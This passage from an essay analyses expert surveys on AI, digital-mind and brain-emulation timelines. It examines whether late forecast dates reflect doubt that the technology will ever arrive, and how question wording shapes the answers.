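The probability of "never" is the yearly chance that research stops, divided by the yearly chance that it stops or succeeds. In the second row this is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. A slower search leaves more time for something to end it, so the probabilities of "late" and "never" rise together, even though this forecaster does not doubt that the technology is possible and has not confused the two questions.

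The same evidence can also support both answers. A researcher who sees little progress on a hard problem has some reason to think it will take a long time to solve and some reason to think nobody will ever solve it. The fourth view adds something only if people connect the two answers more closely than this evidence justifies.

### Dates that commit the speaker to little

Another explanation for late dates is social. Scientists may be well aware that they doubt general AI will ever exist, but say it is a hundred years away because that is easier than calling it impossible. If they called it impossible, they would have to defend the claim to colleagues and tell funders that the field's central goal is hopeless. Nobody who hears the hundred-year forecast is likely to live long enough to check it.

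Enthusiasts may have a different reason to choose a date a couple of decades away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is soon enough to attract attention but distant enough to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He added that it may also be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

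Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, most commonly 15 to 25 years away, which fits the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. In the same collection, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation between a person's age and how long they expected AI to take (−0.017).

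Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had used to separate the two groups recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, therefore appeared in both groups. The data did not record who was an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

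Armstrong then counted again with the predictors sorted into more suitable groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. He still thought that every group except "everyone else" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. But people who work on AGI presumably do so partly because they expect it to succeed, so their early dates may reflect who joins the field rather than a wish to avoid having their predictions checked.

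The collection has other limits as evidence about AI researchers. It contains public predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect nothing for centuries. It also seems to count Michie's 1972 poll as a single prediction, although most respondents expected a long wait.

Above all, the clustering is little evidence of whether late dates express doubt. Twenty years is not a distant date, and people who choose it usually believe that general AI is coming. Armstrong and Sotala put claims that AI is impossible in a separate category from dated predictions, so their analysis cannot show whether people who give late dates also tend to say "never". That would require a survey asking the same people both when AI will arrive and whether it is possible.

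### What the view predicts for surveys

If a late date and doubt that a technology will ever arrive both express the same sense that it is remote, people who give later dates should also give a higher probability of "never". Someone who expects general AI in 2150 should be more doubtful that it will ever arrive than someone who expects it in 2040. It should also be rare for someone to think that general AI will probably never exist but that it will come within 15 years if it comes at all.

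A survey can test this view fairly only if it asks for a conditional timeline, meaning the date people expect if the technology ever arrives. Doubt about whether it will arrive automatically makes an unconditional median later, so late unconditional dates would go with high probabilities of "never" even if people treated the two questions as completely separate.

Finding no connection between conditional dates and "never" would be strong evidence against the fourth view. A connection would be weaker evidence for it, because there are also good reasons for the two to go together. One is that a major disruption to science could delay the technology or prevent it, but a survey can rule this out by asking respondents to assume no such disruption, as Müller and Bostrom did. The other is that slow progress is evidence for both a later date and "never", which is harder for a survey to rule out.

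The view also predicts that if a survey doesn't offer "never" as an answer, people who would have chosen it will give very late dates instead. If a survey offers both "more than 50 years" and "never", as a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College did, the two groups who choose these answers should have much the same opinions about how AI works and what it still lacks. If possibility and timing are separate questions, the two groups could disagree about something fundamental.

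Surveys could also help separate the psychological explanation from the social one. If scientists give late dates because "never" is awkward to say in public, they should choose "never" more often when their answers are anonymous. If they have only a vague sense that general AI is remote, anonymity should make little difference.

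## What experts say when asked both questions

In a few surveys, researchers asked the same people whether a technology will ever exist and when it will arrive. The results are relevant to the fourth view's prediction that people who give later dates will also be more doubtful that the technology will ever exist.

Only one of the recent surveys is about general AI. Two others are about computers with subjective experience, and one is about computer emulations of brains. Most definitions of general AI don't require consciousness, so doubts about conscious machines have little bearing on it, but these surveys still show how people answer both questions.

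### AGI before 2100, and when if so

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A separate group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

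Since 2050 is a conditional median, it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8, as in the formula F(t) = p × G(t), gives an approximate unconditional timeline:

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Allowing for the chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' unconditional probability reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The 80% is close to a figure in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which summarises AI researchers' forecasts as an 80% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2103.

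These are calculations with group medians, and possibly no panellist holds this combination of beliefs. Multiplying medians can even give a badly misleading result, as an invented panel of three shows:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

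The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median expert gives AGI only a 16% chance by 2050. This example is extreme. For the real panel, the error could be small or in the other direction, and calculating it would require each expert's answers.

The remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI arrives in 2120, and futures in which it arrives earlier but most of the panel refuses to call it AGI, so it is also not the probability that AGI will never arrive.

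### Predicting what a panel will say

Asking what a panel will agree on is different from asking what will happen. The blogger titotal raised this problem with an earlier question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would describe AI progress up to 2030 as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

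An expert's probability that progress will be rapid can differ a lot from their probability that a panel will judge it rapid. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying progress was rapid if it was, and a 20% chance of saying so if it wasn't. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

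The AGI question avoids part of this confusion because the institute asked for the probability that most panellists would agree, rather than the percentage who would. But it still combines a belief about AGI with a belief about the panel. With titotal's error rates, an expert certain that AGI is impossible should answer 20%, and one certain that it will arrive before 2100 should answer 90%. An expert who answered 80% would be about 86% sure that AGI will exist by then. These error rates are invented, but people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so a panel could well make mistakes in either direction.

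The institute's researchers corrected the wording of their report and defended the design. They want to score the forecasts later, so they need an agreed way to decide what happened, and a panel vote provides one. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened, so it is useful to ask them what their colleagues will say. A reader commenting on titotal's post pointed out that researchers often ask about other people's answers because respondents may be reluctant to give embarrassing answers of their own.

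These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answers cannot show whether an expert thinks AGI is possible. A survey can ask experts both what they believe and what they predict the panel will conclude, as titotal recommends.

### Possible, ever and by when

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) and asked them directly whether digital minds are possible. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

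The questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), asked first how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, then how likely it is that anyone will ever create them, and then how likely it is that the first will exist by each of five years. The answers were:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% | 86.4% |
| Ever created | 73% | 70.7% |
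| Created by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |

Means are more useful than medians here because they can be subtracted. On average, participants gave a 13.6% chance that digital minds are impossible, a 15.7% chance that they are possible but nobody will ever create one, and an 8.1% chance that the first will be created after 2100. Doubt about possibility therefore made up roughly half of the average probability that digital minds will never be created, and other obstacles made up the rest.

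Participants described some of these obstacles in their comments. Regulation might prevent digital minds, or people might decide against creating them to avoid having obligations to them. When participants explained their dates, the barrier they mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would stop the work before it succeeded. Caviola and Saad point out that this risk accumulates over time, so it should lower the probabilities for later years more than for earlier ones.

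Doubt about whether digital minds will ever exist also pushed the group's median date later. The group gave a 50% chance that digital minds will exist by 2050, but it reached half of its total probability that they will ever exist by the late 2030s. That earlier date is roughly its conditional median, the median date assuming digital minds will exist at some point, and it is more than a decade before 2050.

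These participants answered the questions differently, but the survey made that easy. Someone who has just written 90% for "possible" and reads "ever created" on the next line can see that the second number should be no higher. People might separate the questions less carefully in conversation, or when a survey asks only for a date.

The comments also show how one answer can determine another. One participant estimated the probability for 2100 by slightly lowering their probability for "ever", reasoning that digital minds would very likely have arrived by then if they were ever going to. This is a coherent way to forecast, but the resulting answer for 2100 reflects little independent thinking about timing.

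Another participant expected researchers to overcome many barriers soon. The participant thought that if digital minds still didn't exist after that, the remaining barriers were probably hard and would last another 15 to 25 years. The probability of digital minds would therefore rise quickly, then slowly, then faster again as researchers overcame the hard barriers, before levelling off. This person evidently had a view about which barriers researchers would overcome first, not just a feeling about how far away digital minds are.

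Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, so the 90% isn't a reliable estimate of what scientists in general think. Participants may also have interpreted the question about possibility differently, since one objected that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the laws of nature.

### AI researchers and the American public

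Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used a larger and less selective sample. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults chosen to represent the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Only about 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the email did not reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, so interest in the topic is unlikely to explain who replied.

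Some respondents got a fixed-years question about 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others got a fixed-probabilities question. Everyone then estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist:

| | Median probability of never | Mean | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 10% | 29% | 1% to 50% |
| Public | 25% | 37% | 3% to 70% |

The researchers' mean probability for "never" is almost three times the median because a quarter of them gave it 50% or more, while half gave it 10% or less. The median alone does not show this large group of doubters.

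On the fixed-years form, the researchers' mean probability of a conscious AI system by 2100 was 61%, and the public's was 58%. Together with the mean probabilities of never, these show how much probability is left for a later arrival. The figures from Caviola and Saad are similar:

| Group | By 2100 | After 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad's participants | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| AI researchers | 61% | 10% | 29% |
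| American public | 58% | 5% | 37% |

The rows for the researchers and the public are approximate, because only the people who got the fixed-years form gave a probability for 2100.

All three groups thought that if conscious machines do not arrive this century, they probably never will. This could be because people hardly distinguish "not for a hundred years" from "never", as a supporter of the fourth view might say, or because they carefully separate the questions and have fairly short conditional timelines. Under the second explanation, for example, someone who thinks there is a 71% chance that conscious machines will ever arrive, with a conditional median of 27 years and a constant yearly chance, also leaves only about 10% for arrival after 2100.

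The public thought it more likely than the researchers did that conscious AI would never exist, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's dated forecasts, they found no significant difference between the two groups' median years. If both answers came from a single sense of how remote conscious AI is, the public should also have given later dates.

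This is modest evidence against the fourth view. Two groups can differ in one answer for many reasons, and the answers could still be closely related within each group. Also, about half of the dates came from a form with no option to answer "never".

### Treating "never" as the next date after 2100

Earlier in the same survey, Dreksler and colleagues did offer "never" as an answer. They asked respondents when an AI system would first be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities, and the other options were 2024, 2034, and "2100 or later". One capacity was intelligence, which the survey described as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment.

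The researchers appear to have numbered the four answers from 1 to 4 and averaged them to compare the groups. The public averaged 1.60 for intelligence, 2.51 for subjective experience and 3.23 for emotions. The AI researchers averaged 1.72, 2.36 and 2.84.

This scoring puts "never" one step after "2100 or later", just as 2034 is one step after 2024, so in effect it treats "never" as a very late date. An average of 3 could mean that everybody chose "2100 or later", or that they were deeply split, with half choosing 2034 and half choosing "never".

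If the scores do run from 1 to 4, the averages still show that at most 20% of the public chose "never" for intelligence and at least 23% chose it for emotions. A larger share for intelligence would have pushed its average above 1.60. People evidently doubt some mental capacities far more than others, although intelligence in this broad sense is much less demanding than general AI.

### Dates from people who doubt the technology will arrive

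On the fixed-probabilities form in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, respondents had to type a year and could not answer "never". Anyone who thought there was more than a 10% chance that the technology would never arrive therefore could not truthfully give a year by which it was 90% likely to arrive.

On the fourth view, these people should have typed very distant years, and a few did. The researchers' mean year for 90% was 2254 but their median was 2100, so some answers must have been centuries later than the rest. Dreksler and colleagues discarded any year from 9999 onwards, which may be why they counted five fewer researchers at the 90% level than at the 50% level.

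Most people gave much earlier years. The median year by which respondents put the probability at 90% was 2100 among the researchers and 2075 among the public. People who were instead given fixed years and asked for probabilities were far less confident. Their median probability for 2100 was 70% among the researchers and 60% among the public.

Some respondents must have contradicted themselves. At least half of the public gave "never" a probability of 25% or more, and three quarters of the public's usable answers to the 90% question were 2150 or earlier. Unless the people who got this form were unusually confident, at least around a fifth of them must have given both answers. Taken literally, they believed conscious AI was 90% likely by 2150 and at least 25% likely never to exist.

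One explanation is that the respondents took the question about years to mean "if it happens at all, when?" If so, they set their doubt aside when giving dates and expressed it when asked about "never". Their dates would then be conditional timelines, although they were not asked for those, which would suggest that people can separate the two judgements without being told to.

Another possible explanation is that people typed a round number such as 2100 without checking it against their other answers. Dreksler and colleagues say only that the missing option may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. The problem seems to affect mainly the forecasts at the 90% level, since median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two forms.

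### Neuroscientists on emulating a brain

A whole brain emulation is a digital copy of a brain that works and responds as the original would. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about it between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. About three quarters finished the questionnaire.

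Participants chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The options ran from 2025 to 2200, followed by "never". The median answers were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that only 10.3% of the neuroscientists who answered gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. So most did not use a date a century away to mean "impossible". At least half also gave a year by which they thought human emulation would be 90% likely, which implies that they were at least 90% confident it would happen eventually. However, some people who chose 2200 may have had later dates in mind, because the instructions told participants to choose the closest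 year on the list.

The answers about what is possible in theory look surprisingly low by comparison. Participants estimated the chance that someone could in theory use an animal's brain, preserved with its structure intact, to make an emulation with the animal's memories. The median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells.

A person can consistently give 40% on the theoretical question and 90% for human emulation by 2200, because the theoretical question concerns only one route to emulation. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's authors, concludes from the doubters' other answers that their main objection was that a brain's structure is not enough, and that scientists would also need to record the brain in action. Someone with that objection can still expect emulation by another route.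 McKenzie, who works for an organisation that preserves brains, thinks the objection is probably wrong.

The 62% is harder to reconcile with the dates, because in that case scientists have both the structure and the recordings. Perhaps some participants were relying on methods that the question did not mention, or assumed that emulation is possible when they gave dates. The medians may also come from different participants.

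Researchers can also ask whether something is possible without specifying a date. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* describes a survey of doctors about preserving patients' brains in the hope that later technology could revive them. Of the doctors, 27.9% called this somewhat or very plausible and 47% somewhat or very implausible. The doctors also estimated how likely it was that a well-preserved patient's brain would keep enough information for revival to be technologically possible "even in the distant future". With this wording, a doctor who expects the technology in a thousand years has no reason to give a lower estimate than one who expects it in fifty.

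### "Never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey

Surveys about human-level AI offered "never" as an answer well before the recent ones. In their 2012–2013 survey of 170 people, Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. For each probability, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

Each tick sets an upper limit on p, the respondent's probability that HLMI will ever exist:

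| "Never" at this level | People | Share | What it implies about p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | below 10% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% | below 50% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% | below 90% |

Anyone who ticked "never" at one probability level should also have ticked it at the higher ones. If everyone did so, 2 people put the probability that HLMI would ever arrive below 10%, another 5 put it between 10% and 50%, and another 21 put it between 50% and 90%. The other 142, if they all gave years, put it at 90% or more.

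Three quarters of the people who ticked "never" at 90% still gave a year by which they thought HLMI was as likely as not to exist, so ticking "never" did not necessarily mean they thought it was impossible. A headline that 16.5% of experts said "never" would be very misleading about what they believed, even though it would report their answers accurately.

These respondents seem much more confident than the AI researchers in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a quarter of whom gave "never" a probability of 50% or more. Much of the difference may come from the surveys' different subjects, since many people who expect machines to do human jobs doubt that machines will be conscious. Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which excluded catastrophe, the barrier that Caviola and Saad's participants mentioned most often.

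Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates, so their mean year of 2081 for a 50% chance excludes the seven most doubtful people.

### No method, or methods nobody knows yet

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents choose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI from a list. Among respondents, 32.5% chose methods that are "currently completely unknown", and 17.8% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

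About 30 people chose the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI. If they were right, nobody would build it, so they should have ticked "never" at every probability level. But only two people ticked "never" at 10%, and only seven at 50%. At least 23 or so of the 30 therefore either skipped the question or contradicted themselves by giving a year for a 50% chance of HLMI.

So many experts are unlikely to have held both opinions. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, or that HLMI would come from engineering in general rather than a particular research programme. Others may have clicked carelessly. The 17.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share who thought HLMI impossible, and the dates suggest that the share was much smaller.

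Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If the fourth view is right, people who thought that HLMI needed an unknown method, or that no method would help, should have given later dates.

This evidence against the fourth view is weak, however. The "no method" answers are unreliable, and people who chose unknown methods could also choose known ones, so they may not have thought an unknown method was essential. If Müller and Bostrom used only numerical dates in this comparison, as they did in their averages, they also excluded the "never" answers.

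### A vote at Dartmouth in 2006

Müller and Bostrom also published results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. The audience included well-known AI researchers, graduate students and a few theorists, who voted with wireless devices. Three of the questions offered "never":

| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought |
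|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19% | 49% | 46% |
| Later | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| Votes | 123 | 89 | 110 |

On the first question, 50 people chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Each person had to choose one answer, so the vote does not show whether those who chose "more than 50 years" were confident that human-level AI would come, or whether those who chose "never" were certain that it wouldn't.

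Answers to the other questions suggest that many "never" voters had a particular objection to the first one. Fifty people thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 15 thought that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Thirteen fewer people voted on the question about architecture. If nobody new voted on it, at least 22 people chose "never" for machine intelligence but not for understanding the brain, even if all 13 who skipped it were "never" voters.

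These answers are compatible if the phrase "every aspect" made the first question more demanding. Someone might expect machines to simulate reasoning but never grief or a sense of humour. That would be a belief about what machines can do, and a general feeling that AI is far away would not easily explain it.

### What experts think their colleagues believe

If scientists give late dates in public because "never" is awkward to say, their colleagues should think they are more optimistic than their anonymous survey answers show. Two of the surveys give some evidence on this, because they asked people to guess the typical answer in their own group.

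In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers who were asked about fixed years guessed that the typical AI researcher would give conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2034. The actual median was 25%, so they overestimated each other's optimism. Researchers who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% guessed that their colleagues' median answer would be about 2050, which was almost exactly right.

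Caviola and Saad found the opposite among their specialists in AI research and policy. On average, the specialists guessed that their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 was 32%, but it was 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing short timelines, though they also mention other explanations, such as a sample with too many optimists.

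The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of these guesses was about whether a technology would never arrive. Pressure of some kind may still affect what scientists say in public, but the evidence does not show that they routinely give a late date to hide doubts that a technology is possible.

### Whether later dates go with a higher probability of never

The most direct test of how the two beliefs relate is to compare when each person expects the technology to arrive, assuming it does, with the probability the same person gives that it never will. Group medians cannot show this relationship, because a survey could report a median date of 2050 and a median 20% probability of never whether the most doubtful people gave the latest dates or the earliest.

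Even with every panellist's answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's questions would not provide a clean test, because of the cut-off at 2100. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 are both certain that AGI will arrive one day and that the panel will recognise it. One expects a 5% chance each year and the other 0.5%. The first should give a 98% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2039. The second should give a 31% chance and a conditional median of 2060. The second forecaster therefore gives both a later date and a lower probability for this century, although both are certain that AGI will arrive.

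Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues calculated correlations among their participants' answers, including the dates for 50% confidence. They mostly discuss correlations among beliefs about memory and preservation. For example, people who thought that a preserved brain would retain readable memories also tended to think that someone could in theory use it to make an emulation, with a correlation of 0.52. They do not discuss a correlation between these theoretical beliefs and the dates.

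Caviola and Saad's questions are better suited to the test because they include "ever". Dividing a participant's probability for 2050 by the same person's probability of "ever" gives the chance of arrival by 2050 if digital minds arrive at all. Consider three possible participants:

| | Ever | By 2050 | By 2050, if ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| First doubter | 45% | 30% | 67% |
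| Second doubter | 45% | 10% | 22% |

The first doubter has the same conditional timeline as the believer and disagrees only about whether digital minds will ever exist. The second also has a later conditional timeline. If most doubters resemble the first, people are answering the two questions separately, and if most resemble the second, the answers are connected. The year 2050 suits this comparison better than 2100 because at least one participant worked out the answer for 2100 from the answer for "ever".

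Dreksler and colleagues have enough respondents for a stronger test. They plan to release the individual answers when a journal publishes their paper. The fixed-years answers are the safest to use, because many people who got the other form may already have given conditional dates.

A correlation would still need careful interpretation. McKenzie gives a reason why people who believe a technology is possible should expect it sooner. He lists six conditions for reviving someone from a preserved brain, including that preservation keeps the necessary information, that organisations maintain the brain for long enough, and that someone develops the technology. He warns against treating these as independent. If preservation does keep the information, evidence of this should accumulate and attract people and money, which would make the later steps more likely.

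The same could be true of general AI. Someone confident that it is possible has reason to expect encouraging results, which would attract more investment and make it arrive earlier. They could keep the two questions entirely separate and still give an earlier date than a doubter.

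## How survey wording and analysis affect the answers

The way researchers word survey questions or process the answers can create a link between late predicted dates and doubts that a technology will arrive, even if respondents' beliefs about the two are unrelated. It can also hide a link that exists.

The surveys of machine learning researchers that AI Impacts helped to run in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are useful for studying these effects because randomly chosen groups got different versions of the same question. Their forecasts are now out of date, since the last survey closed in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

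### Asking for a year

AI Impacts (2022) asked, "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor", and provided three boxes, for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The question presupposes that full automation of labor (FAOL) will come. Someone who thinks it never will has no correct number to give, as in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, where respondents had to type a year. They can leave the boxes empty, write a word, enter a huge number, or answer as if FAOL will come and say when they would expect it. The same belief may therefore be recorded as a date millions of years away or as one quite soon.

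Other respondents got a fixed-years question, which asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years. A doubter can truthfully answer it with zeros. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two forms of the question logically equivalent. But they report that 2016 respondents who estimated probabilities for given years generally gave later forecasts than those who gave years for given probabilities. Grace (2022) found the same effect in the 2022 survey, and it appeared again in 2023.

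### The raw answers from 2023

Researchers usually publish these forecasts as a single curve for the whole group. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, also published the answers as people gave them. These are the medians for people who had to name a number of years:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
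| Full automation of labor | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |

And these are the medians for people who had to name a probability:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Full automation of labor | 0% | 2% | 10% |

For HLMI, the first group reached 50% after 20 years and the second after 40. For full automation, one group gave a 50% chance in 70 years and the other a 10% chance within 50 years. One person could hold both of those opinions if they expected most of the progress to come between years 50 and 70, even though the figures look further apart than those for HLMI. At the 10% level, the two groups were ten years apart.

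Doubt that HLMI will ever arrive could produce a gap about as large as the one observed. Suppose that people asked for years ignore the possibility that HLMI will never arrive, and people asked for probabilities take it into account. If the typical respondent gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever arriving, a 50% chance within 20 years when asked for years becomes 0.6 × 50% = 30% when asked for probabilities, which is what the second group answered.

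### A gap that doubt cannot explain

However, the same kind of gap appears for milestones that almost nobody doubts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives medians for several occupations, and for some years the two forms can be compared directly:

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance, from people who named years | Chance, from people who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
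| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

For the retail salesperson, the most useful case, the people who named probabilities gave a median chance of 91.5% that machines would be able to do the job within 50 years, so the typical respondent had little doubt that it would happen. That much doubt would lower a 90% chance within 20 years to about 82%, but the median answer for 20 years was 60%.

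The 2023 answers confirm this. About half of the people who gave probabilities put the chance of automating the salesperson's job by 2043 at 50% or less. Among those who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then. The form of the question changes people's dates even when "never" is hardly a factor, so the 60% figure for HLMI is not a reliable measure of how much doubt people left out.

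Nobody has established why the forms differ. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, so it is not peculiar to AI experts. Perhaps people who see "50 years" and know little about the subject hesitate to name a high probability, while people who see "90%" hesitate to name a year beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes. Either habit would produce a gap in the direction the surveys found.

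### The two forms outside AI

Decision analysts have long used both forms to ask people about uncertain quantities. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment in which participants found either the value that matched a fixed probability or the probability that matched a fixed value. Fixed values, which correspond to fixed years, did slightly but consistently better. They led to more accurate and more orderly answers, took a little less time, and suited most participants better. This is a small reason to prefer the fixed-years form for AI. The experiment had no equivalent of "never", because every quantity it asked about had some value.

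Wording alone can change when people expect an event to happen, even if the event is certain, such as their own death. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked people either how likely they were to live to various ages or how likely they were to die by those ages. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the "live to" wording gave life expectancies 7.4 to 9.2 years longer than the "die by" wording.

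Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by Framing both Lengthens and Shortens Life*, found a similar gap when they calculated each estimate from a series of probabilities, with the "die by" wording lowering estimates by six years. But when they asked people for a single age, the same wording raised estimates by three years. So researchers can't correct for wording by adding or subtracting a standard number of years.

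These results suggest that many people don't have a date in mind until someone asks, and then work one out from whatever the question brings to their attention. Adamczewski notes that AI researchers' forecasts are so sensitive to wording that a purist might say expert opinion is unstable or undefined, rather than that the experts disagree.

### What the AI researchers read first

The question order and instructions also differed between HLMI and full automation. In all three surveys, the combined forecasts put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. In 2016 the gap was especially wide in the near term. For a date 20 years ahead, the median probability was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

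Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

As Grace and colleagues point out, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who feared a war or a collapse could therefore give a lower probability for full automation but not for HLMI. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 results, the chance of full automation by 2051 was only 20%, while the chance of HLMI by then was over 50%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would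 have had to see at least a 60% chance that it would prevent automation that would otherwise have arrived by then.

### An average of 784,000 years

The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, which doesn't reflect a typical opinion. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues explain that they replaced such answers with 100,000,000 years before the analysis.

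Only a few people can have done this. If the random split was even, just under 390 of the 774 people asked about full automation were asked for a number of years. Three answers of 100 million years would by themselves give 390 people a mean of about 770,000 years, so three people probably account for nearly all of the mean. By the same arithmetic, there were probably about two such answers at the 10% level and four at the 90% level. For HLMI, which more than twice as many people forecast, there were probably about four at the 90% level and none at the 50% level.

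In the 2023 survey, about 1% of respondents or fewer wrote that the chance would never reach 90%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered a box marked "never", 16.5% ticked it for the 90% level. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were a decade apart and drew on different groups of experts. But the later survey's milestones were more demanding, which should have produced more "never" answers. The box probably explains much of the difference. If so, most people who would have ticked it in 2023 typed an ordinary number of years instead.

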